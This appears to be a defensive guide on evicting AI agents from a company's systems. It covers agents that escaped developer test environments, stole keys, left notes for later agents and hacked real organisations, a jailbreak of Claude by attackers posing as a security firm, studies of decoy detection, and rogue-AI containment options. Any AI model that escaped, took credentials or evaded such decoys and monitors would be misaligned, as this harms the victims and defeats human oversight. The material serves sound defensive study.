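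Decoys can make alarms more accurate. A fake credential that no employee or program has any reason to use should produce very few false alarms, so a company can set a stronger automatic response to its use than to an unusual workload. Decoys also work well against an intruder that tries everything quickly. The agent in Amazon's experiment tested a decoy credential within ten seconds, and SANS expects an agent issuing thousands of commands to touch a decoy within the first hour. Hugging Face had no decoys in July, and its team said in the debrief that it should have.

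## Who can stop an agent whose model runs somewhere else?

A freeze or a decoy protects the ticket company's account, but the agent's model and scaffolding may be on computers the company doesn't know about. Even after the engineer removes all four footholds, the agent can keep attacking the ticket company or another target until the task ends, the operator's money runs out or someone stops it.

The ticket company can't lawfully stop the agent by breaking into those computers. US computer crime law has no general exception for victims who hack back, and the computer they break into may belong to another victim, as the Modal sandbox did in the attack on Hugging Face. The company therefore needs help from someone who already controls part of the agent, or who has legal power over those who do.

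| Who | What they can usually see | What they can switch off | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's records and the machines it runs on | The agent and every copy the operator controls | Copies the operator has lost track of |
| Model provider | The customer's account and the text going to and from the model | Access to the model | Scaffolding, which can use another model |
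| Cloud host | Who rents a machine and where its traffic goes | The machine | The model, and scaffolding on other hosts |
| Police and courts | Records they can order others to hand over | Servers and domains that an order can reach | Machines in countries that don't cooperate |

The ticket company can't rely on any of them to remove the footholds in its account, so it should close its own systems without waiting. Hugging Face, for example, cut the agents off a week before it and OpenAI connected their investigations.

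### The operator

The operator (the person or organisation running the agent) can observe it best. An operator who never intended the attack also has good reason to help, but the victim must first identify the operator. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. A victim that suspects an agent therefore has several laboratories to ask, though the agent may turn out to belong to a criminal.

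The ticket company could send each laboratory the same short report, with the times of the intruder's actions, the addresses they came from and the name of the false identity. A laboratory that keeps its agents' transcripts can search them for that name in minutes. If it finds a match, the company should ask for a list of every system and credential the agent touched, which would show much of the intrusion's extent. It should also ask exactly what has stopped, since OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the research model's family four days after stopping the model itself.

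Few companies have planned for that conversation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS published a readiness check for security leaders on whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

If the operator is a criminal, a message mainly reveals what the responders know, so the company has to go to the businesses the criminal depends on instead.

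### The model provider

A model provider can stop an agent in the middle of its work, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did in 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese government. *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded.

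The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a law firm's summary of the case, so closing the group's accounts removed most of its labour at once. Closing accounts would have had little effect on a group that used a model only to polish its phishing emails.

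Anthropic mapped the operation over the ten days after detecting it and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* describes. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after detection.

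Ten days is quick for an espionage case. Midnight Blizzard had been in Microsoft's email for more than six weeks before Microsoft noticed. But the agents in Unit 42's ransomware case needed less than ten hours for a whole attack, so an operator with one unbanned account could have run 24 attacks of that length in ten days. Anthropic had to choose between speed and secrecy, as a victim does after finding one foothold. It chose to limit the harm by banning accounts as it went.

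The bans didn't evict anyone from the victims' systems. Anthropic's announcement describes Claude creating backdoors during the campaign, and the group's human members could still have used any that the victims hadn't closed. The notices to victims therefore mattered as much as the bans. Anthropic could see the group working on about 30 targets, which no victim could have seen from its own logs.

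Most of the evidence that the response succeeded comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits a dedicated team that investigates misuse of its models. That team could see what the group did through Claude, but could not have directly seen anything the group later did with another company's model.

A victim that wants a provider's help may not know which provider to ask. The ticket company's logs normally show the address of the scaffolding, which is what logs in, but the model can be running anywhere. If the intruder has put the scaffolding on one of the company's own machines, that machine's outgoing traffic may lead to a provider, and its disk may hold the key the agent uses to reach the model. A provider can match that key to an account almost immediately.

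Without a key, a provider can search for unusual text the agent must have handled, such as the name of the false identity. This works only if the provider has kept the text. Some business customers have agreements that it won't be kept, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the agent used another model. The company should send only credentials it has already revoked, because a report containing working ones creates another copy for somebody to steal.

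The timing of a ban also matters to the victim. If the provider closes the account on Friday evening and the ticket company can't remove the footholds until Monday, a human operator has the weekend to use them. If the intruder is quiet, the provider and the company should agree on a time. If the agent is copying the customer database, the provider should cut the agent off immediately.

When an attacker runs models on the victim's own cloud account, as in Unit 42's ransomware case, the victim can stop that use by revoking the stolen keys and ending the sessions opened with them, without contacting anyone else.

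### The cloud host

The host rents out the machines that run the scaffolding, the command-and-control server or both. It is usually the easiest party to find. Public registries list who is responsible for each internet address and where to report abuse, so the engineer can find a contact for an address in her logs within minutes.

A host knows who pays for a machine and can suspend it, but often doesn't look at what the customer runs on it. The ticket company should ask the host to save a copy of the machine's disk and memory before shutting it down. The copy may contain the agent's logs, as the Modal sandbox did.

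Cloud hosts can give only limited help against an agent that moves between machines. The agents at Hugging Face used many short-lived sandboxes, and a host that takes a day to answer an abuse report may find that the machine no longer exists. The host may also need evidence before it disconnects a paying customer, who could be another victim. If the address belongs to a hijacked home router, as in the KV botnet, no cloud host controls the machine.

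### Police and courts

Police can force a provider or host to cooperate when a request fails. Prosecutors have obtained orders to seize servers and delete malware from victims' machines, as they did with Qakbot. These orders take time to prepare and have little force in a country that won't enforce them, so a victim can't count on one during the first day of an intrusion.

Reporting an intrusion on the first day is still worthwhile, partly to protect evidence. Under US law, a government agency can require an email or cloud provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days while investigators seek a court order. A victim can ask the provider to preserve them but can't require it.

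In the United States, a victim can contact its local FBI office or report online to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. On 1 December 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step programme called Countershift. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes his aim to "streamline reporting" so that possible intrusions reach people who can respond immediately. Police who receive many reports can also notice that one agent has attacked several companies, which no single victim could see.

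### When the operator runs the model

A criminal who downloads a model's weights doesn't need a provider, so no provider can close the account, spot the campaign, search its own records or warn the other targets. The developer can stop offering the weights for download, but can't recall copies that people already have. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that people can use and modify open-source models with little oversight, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect.

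Independence from commercial providers also helped Hugging Face's defenders, who turned to a downloaded model when those providers' filters blocked their work. A rule that made such models harder to get would affect defenders as well as attackers.

Someone who runs a model privately may still be renting the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, needs about a terabyte of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Holding the weights alone would take at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. Many criminals would rent these chips, and the rental company could switch them off if it knew what the criminals were doing. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. Such tracking would be much less useful against a smaller model that fits on one ordinary machine.

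### The October 2026 practices for developers

The fullest US guidance on stopping an agent at its source is the document that NIST, NSA and CISA released in October 2026, after the summer's escapes. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists its ten practices under five stages:

| Stage | What the practices cover |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff and organisational readiness |
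| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; sharing information publicly |

Much of the advice on persistence concerns the developer's own test systems. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping the channels through which weights could be copied or models run unmonitored, using each machine for only one task, and limiting communication between agents. They also recommend restricting network access to approved destinations where possible and routing the traffic through a monitored gateway. OpenAI's experience supports the advice about single-use machines. If it had replaced its package store after each test without carrying over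 the files, later agents would not have found the stolen signing key there.

The agencies ask developers to write a shutdown policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and to build the means to enforce it automatically. Developers should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly after an incident or a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Victims also need containment agreed in advance, but a developer can apply it to the agent itself. A tested policy could have shortened the delay between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and its first steps to stop the test runs.

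The developer is then supposed to verify containment before it lets agents resume. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. An executive who asked for proof that the repair to OpenAI's package store had fixed every flaw might have postponed the 7 July restart, though the responders may not have known of any other flaws.

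All of this depends on the developer noticing the incident. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies recommend that both humans and AI systems test the controls, and that developers work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics want established cybersecurity firms to do more of this work, and object to developers' dependence on a few small research organisations such as METR.

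The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which a victim could use if it suspects a laboratory's agent. These practices are voluntary, so the ticket company can't be sure that a given laboratory has such a channel or monitors it on weekends.

### The cost of late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

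Both judgements can be right. The breach did little direct harm, but for at least two months the government had no chance to assess the harm itself, or to respond if it had been greater. A victim that doesn't know about a breach has no reason to save logs or replace credentials.

Suppose a laboratory's agent entered the ticket company's account on 10 June and the laboratory reported it on 15 September, 97 days later. Amazon's cloud shows customers 90 days of control-plane history by default. Unless the company had stored its logs elsewhere, the first week of the intrusion, when the agent probably created its first footholds, would be missing. Any long-lived key the agent had copied would also have worked for all 97 days, including for anyone else who found the copy.

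A developer may want to finish its investigation before contacting anybody, because an early report may be wrong and may expose the company to a lawsuit. But a developer that has stopped its own agent has no intruder to tip off, so secrecy is a poor reason to wait. It can send the time, the addresses and the affected system on the first day and supply the details later. CISA's November alert links to separate advice for service providers on communicating during an incident, which suggests that the agency thinks the problem extends beyond AI developers.

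### The missing instructions for victims

The practices have drawn criticism for serving the developers of escaped agents better than the organisations those agents enter. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The list of practices gives this some support. It starts from the position of an organisation that controls the agent and can shut down the model and collect transcripts, which the ticket company cannot do.

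The obvious reply is that the agencies didn't write the document for victims. Its title limits it to training and evaluation, and NIST, NSA and CISA say it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Victims have other guidance, including NIST's general guide to incident response. CISA's November alert, published three days before Parnes' article, also tells defenders to prepare plans for stolen identities, exposed credentials and misuse of APIs.

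That reply is fair, although NSA (2026) weakened it by encouraging every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices and calling them particularly crucial for network defenders. A defender who followed that advice would find useful material on evidence and drills, but the instructions are for the operator's side of the incident.

The gap also remains when the documents are read together. CISA's alert covers the victim's own systems and doesn't explain how to identify a model provider, what to send it or when to ask for a shutdown. NIST may provide more guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cites a federal plan to add AI to the existing response guidance for public bodies and private companies.

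Until then, the ticket company could write its own page of instructions, listing emergency contacts at its cloud provider, the main AI developers and the FBI, and naming who may call them at night. The page would also include a blank report with spaces for times, addresses and unusual names, and a reminder to ask for records to be kept. The company should test the contacts once or twice a year, because writing to an address that nobody monitors could delay help by a whole weekend.

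### An agent that nobody controls

All these instructions depend on somebody still being able to switch the agent off. RAND researchers have studied emergencies in which nobody may be able to. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An escaped test agent that its developer can shut down falls well short of that definition.

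They found that governments and developers had no shared way to recognise such an emergency and no clear threshold for declaring one. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection would be essential but might not be enough. Containment could fail altogether if the AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment and practise deciding when to escalate, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

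Their report came out in July 2025, a year before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. The October practices define a control incident and call for severity scores. But the agencies still list those scores as future work, so a government official would have no agreed score at which to treat an escaped agent as a national emergency.

Even after declaring an emergency, officials might not know who or what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials recommending a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how the United States dealt with other countries. If officials mistook an uncontrolled agent for a foreign government's weapon, they might retaliate against a country that could have helped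 them stop it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. One country could in principle take each measure quickly on its own.

One option is to shut down the global internet, for example by interfering with the protocols that networks use to exchange traffic. This may be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, since each copy could keep running on its own machine and reconnect when the internet returned. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and the people trying to find the copies would also lose their connections.

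Another option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The United States caused such a pulse in 1962 with a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. Geometry limits the direct pulse from that height to a circle extending about 1,370 miles along the ground in every direction, which covers about 3% of the Earth's surface. A widely spread AI would probably have copies outside that circle, and people inside it could lose electricity and communications.

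The remaining measure is to release specialised AI to counter the rogue one. It would have to work on millions of machines whose owners had not agreed to it, and its makers would have to be sure they could control it. In 2003, somebody tried something much simpler, releasing a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's security update. Welchia produced so much traffic while looking for machines to repair that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect.

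## How can responders tell that the agent is gone?

A month after the ticket company removes every foothold it knows about, its logs show nothing unusual. That isn't enough for the engineer to tell her managers that the agent is gone, because the logs would look the same if the agent still had a way in and was not using it.

At Hugging Face, many of the agents stopped early on Sunday 12 July, more than a day before the company cut their access. Someone watching only for activity that day might have thought the intrusion was ending, but the stolen credentials still worked.

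### What a quiet month is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a foothold survived the eviction. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would still have a foothold and 700 would be clean. If a surviving foothold shows visible activity once every 10 days on average, only about 15 of the 300 will stay quiet for 30 days. All 700 clean companies will be quiet too. About 15 of the 715 quiet companies would therefore still have a foothold, so a quiet month cuts the chance from 30% to about 2%.

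If a surviving foothold shows activity on average only once every 100 days, about 222 of the 300 will stay quiet for the month. The chance that a foothold remains is then 222 out of 922, or about 24%, so the quiet month is very weak evidence that the agent is gone.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance that a foothold survived, *r* is the average number of visible actions per day and *t* is the number of quiet days, the remaining chance is

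*p* × exp(−*rt*) / (*p* × exp(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*).

| Average time between visible actions | Chance after 30 quiet days | Chance after 90 quiet days | Quiet days needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2% | Under 0.01% | 38 |
| 30 days | 14% | 2% | 113 |
| 100 days | 24% | 15% | 375 |
| 1 year | 28% | 25% | 1,368 |

The formula assumes that activity occurs at random times at a constant average rate, and that monitoring detects all of it. If monitoring detects only half of the actions in the 10-day case, the chance that the agent is still present after a quiet month rises from 2% to 9%. If an intruder has set a foothold to wait 60 days before doing anything, 30 quiet days are no evidence that it is gone.

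The company also won't know which row of the table applies. If a surviving foothold is equally likely to be the 10-day kind or the 100-day kind, a quiet month leaves a 14% chance that one is still there. Any that remains is almost certainly the 100-day kind, because responders would probably have noticed a 10-day one by then. Silence is therefore better evidence against an active agent than against a spare key that the operator is saving for later.

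### Looking for footholds directly

The engineer can learn more by searching than by waiting. She needs a baseline, a record of what the systems contained when staff knew they were clean. NIST, NSA and CISA count clean recovery baselines among the established ways to prepare for an incident. The ticket company's baseline might include the reviewed files that define its cluster, a list of cloud identities with their permissions, and the hashes of its container images. She compares the baseline with the current systems and asks somebody to explain every difference.

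The baseline has to be older than the break-in and stored where the intruder could not change it. Without one, staff can only search for known signs of compromise. SANS asks security leaders whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their software, or could only say they had found no evidence of tampering. A matching hash is close to proof that a single image is unaltered. But a baseline cannot reveal a stolen password, because copying a password changes nothing on the company's systems.

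After rotating stolen credentials, staff keep watching for attempts to use the old ones. If a system accepts the old credentials, the eviction is incomplete, but a refused attempt doesn't mean the intruder is still inside.

All of this depends on logs that the intruder could not alter, which is one reason to store them outside the affected systems. CISA also suggests checking for outgoing traffic that is unusual for a system, because agentic frameworks may contact outside services during an attack.

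The engineer also needs to know whether any records are missing. Each machine could send a harmless record every minute, so an hour without one would show logging had stopped. A hash chain can reveal later changes. Each entry includes a hash computed from the entry before it, so editing one entry breaks the chain from that point. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) used hash chains to record experiments with AI agents, and notes that because the entries were unsigned, anyone able to replace the whole log could have recomputed every hash. Keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere else makes such a replacement detectable.

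### A second search by other people

A second team can help responders estimate how many footholds they missed. Suppose the company's own team finds 20 footholds. Outside reviewers then search the saved evidence without seeing the team's list and find 18, of which 15 are also on the list. The reviewers found 15 of the team's 20, or 75%. If their 18 are also 75% of all footholds, the total is 24. Together the two teams found 23, so they probably missed about one.

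Responders can estimate how many footholds they have missed by having two teams search separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which is only partly true if both teams rely on the same logs. Both teams would miss a foothold that left no trace in those logs, so the real number missed is likely to be higher than the estimate.

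The value of outside review also depends on what the reviewers are allowed to examine. CrowdStrike looked for activity that Cloudflare had missed, but METR's work at OpenAI did not cover the repairs at Hugging Face.

### Decoys

Decoy credentials and files can also reveal an intruder that is still inside. *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a 2026 paper on detecting credential theft by AI agents, gives a formula for how likely an intruder is to take a decoy.

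 With *m* real credentials and *k* decoys in view, an intruder who picks one at random and can't tell them apart sets off an alert with probability

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the alarm misses a decoy's use. With 4 real credentials, 12 decoys and an alarm that never fails, the probability is 75%. An intruder who tries two of the 16 has a 95% chance of picking at least one decoy, which is why decoys suit agents that try everything they find. But *Caught in the Act(ivation)* warns that the advantage can collapse if something about the real credentials gives them away.

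The placement of decoys also matters. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, tested an agent on a mock records service that leaked a real key. In two runs with decoys elsewhere on the service, the agent took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. SANS had forecast a hit within an hour, but for an agent issuing thousands of commands.

Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a decoy key in its place. In 60 sessions with a smaller model, the agent exported the records in all 20 with the leak open, none of the 20 with it closed, and none of the 20 with the decoy in its place. The decoy detected the agent in 19 of those last 20 sessions. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, but responders also need to detect attempts after an eviction, and the decoy gave them a way to do that. With only 20 sessions, the true detection rate could plausibly be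 as low as 76%.

The ticket company can use this result because it knows where its intruder found credentials. It can leave a decoy key in the code repository where the developer published the real one, and a decoy password in the secret that the intruder's pod read.

### How quickly decoys expose an agent

Researchers have also tested decoys against larger models and real attack tools. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read each web application's source code and planned decoys for it. A program then sent any visitor it identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers did not know whether there were decoys, but they had been instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

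On 40 tasks based on known critical flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application 26 times without the defence and 5 times with it. The defence cut compromises by ARTEX, the framework in CISA's alert, from 20 to none, and from 15 to none on 20 new tasks. The router identified ARTEX in all 51 valid runs against the basic version of the defence, after a median of five or six requests and less than half a minute. Decoys and fake pages triggered 23 of those identifications. The other 28 came from recognisable attacks on parts of the application that the plan had marked as risky, so decoys alone might have done worse. Roh and colleagues did not test detection without decoys, or an attacker that changed its identity.

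To check for false alarms, a harmless program also browsed the applications in 117 runs, and the router never flagged it as an attacker. That is encouraging, but a router that wrongly flagged 1% of visitors would have a 31% chance of making no mistakes in 117 runs. Real customers would also log in and upload files, which the program didn't do.

A company's own AI agents can also cause false alarms. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used the decoy key instead, and lost its access. A company with its own agents should therefore treat a touched decoy as strong evidence that still needs checking, and choose an automatic response that it can easily undo. Ghifiardi's system, for example, blocked the client for 15 minutes.

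Tracebit (2026) reports a test in which seven models had two hours to attack on Amazon's cloud. When the company used nine deception techniques together, the average number of objectives the models reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. Tracebit also says that in a separate set of 152 runs with five models, no agent completed an attack without setting off at least one decoy alert. The company sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in these results, though the other studies found effects in the same direction.

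Decoys work less well if the attacker expects them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an agent identified decoy systems 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

These experiments all measured agents that were actively attacking. An unused foothold will not trigger a decoy, so decoys can only make activity easier to detect. In the 10-day example, if decoys raised the share of actions that monitoring detects from 50% to 90%, a month without detections would leave a 3% chance of a surviving foothold instead of 9%.

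### Reopening in stages

NIST's incident response guide calls for organisations to declare the end of recovery according to criteria. It is best to write these down before the pressure to reopen begins. The ticket company might use four stages:

| What opens | What must be true first | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt site, for staff only | Staff have fixed the entry path, every cluster record matches a reviewed file, and services refuse the old credentials | A difference that nobody can explain |
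| Sales for a few concerts | A second team has finished its search, decoys are in place, and logs reach the separate store | Use of a decoy, or a gap in the logs |
| All sales | Two days of limited sales have passed without unexplained activity, and a named manager has accepted the remaining risk in writing | Use of a decoy, or an identity that nobody approved |
| New identities and software releases without special approval | At least a month has passed without signs of the intruder, and staff have checked every exception to the freeze | Any new foothold |

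None of the first three stages requires a long period with no sign of the agent, because waiting with the site closed is expensive. Suppose closure costs $150,000 a day and a returning intruder would do $1 million of damage. If there is a 30% chance that a foothold survives, and a surviving foothold would produce visible activity every 10 days on average, one more day of waiting has about a 3% chance of exposing it. That day is worth at most about $29,000, much less than it costs. The company would do better to finish its checks, reopen and keep monitoring. If the damage could reach $10 million, waiting would be worth up to $285,000 a day, and the company should stay closed for longer.

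The intruder may also have no reason to act while the site is closed. A thief who wants card details might not return until customers are buying again, so responders can learn more from the first days of limited sales than from a week offline.

### Before an agent runs again

A developer whose agent has escaped needs to verify containment before running agents again. Fixing the known escape route is not enough, as OpenAI learned with its package store.

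NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. Before a restart, testers can attack the repaired environment to look for other ways out. The agencies limit the use of AI for this testing to cases where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems, since the test could otherwise cause another escape.

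Developers also need to remove anything earlier agents left behind. Johnson reports that the guidance tells testers to search their environments for places where agents could leave each other notes. At OpenAI, these places included the message board and the files that held the stolen signing key. A developer could then start with one agent on a narrow task, have a person watch it, and confirm that the shutdown control works before running hundreds.

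### What drills can measure

In a drill, the organisers plant the footholds themselves, so they can count how many the responders missed, which nobody can do in a real eviction. The ticket company's organisers could plant 20 harmless footholds, keep a sealed list, and add more every hour to imitate an agent. The responders would work until they were willing to declare the intruder gone, and the organisers would then open the list to see which footholds the responders had missed.

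Repeated drills can also supply the starting probability for the Bayes calculation. A team that left a foothold behind in 3 of 10 drills failed 30% of the time, but with so few drills its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 65%, a quiet month in the 10-day case would leave an 8% chance of a surviving foothold.

SANS suggests practising with two serious incidents in the same week. As a simpler test, it proposes picking a service account at random and timing how long staff take to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

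Many organisations have never practised. After intruders breached a US federal agency, CISA found that the agency had never tested its response plan and had not reviewed security alerts continuously.

Few results from drills are public. CISA's red-team exercise at two organisations is one of the most useful because the red team knew what access it still had. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that the two organisations performed very differently. Yet the team kept its cloud access at both. One organisation isolated its workstations within 20 minutes, and without the team's account it might have counted this as a successful eviction.

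### What no check can rule out

The ticket company can search only what it controls. It can't inspect the cloud provider's hardware, so it has to trust the provider's word that the intruder did not get in there. It can't find a copy of the customer database on somebody else's computer, or erase what the agent's operator has learned about how the company's systems fit together. A new kind of foothold could also pass every comparison if it sits somewhere the baseline doesn't cover.

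The agent itself may still be running. Even OpenAI at first missed a saved version from the research model's family, and a victim can see far less than OpenAI could. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that nobody can contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

The engineer should therefore give her managers a narrower statement than "the agent is gone". She could report that staff have removed every foothold they found in the cloud account, the cluster and the build pipeline, that two teams searched separately, and that none of the old credentials work any more. She should add that the logs for one weekend are missing, and that the company doesn't know who has the stolen data or whether the agent is still running elsewhere.
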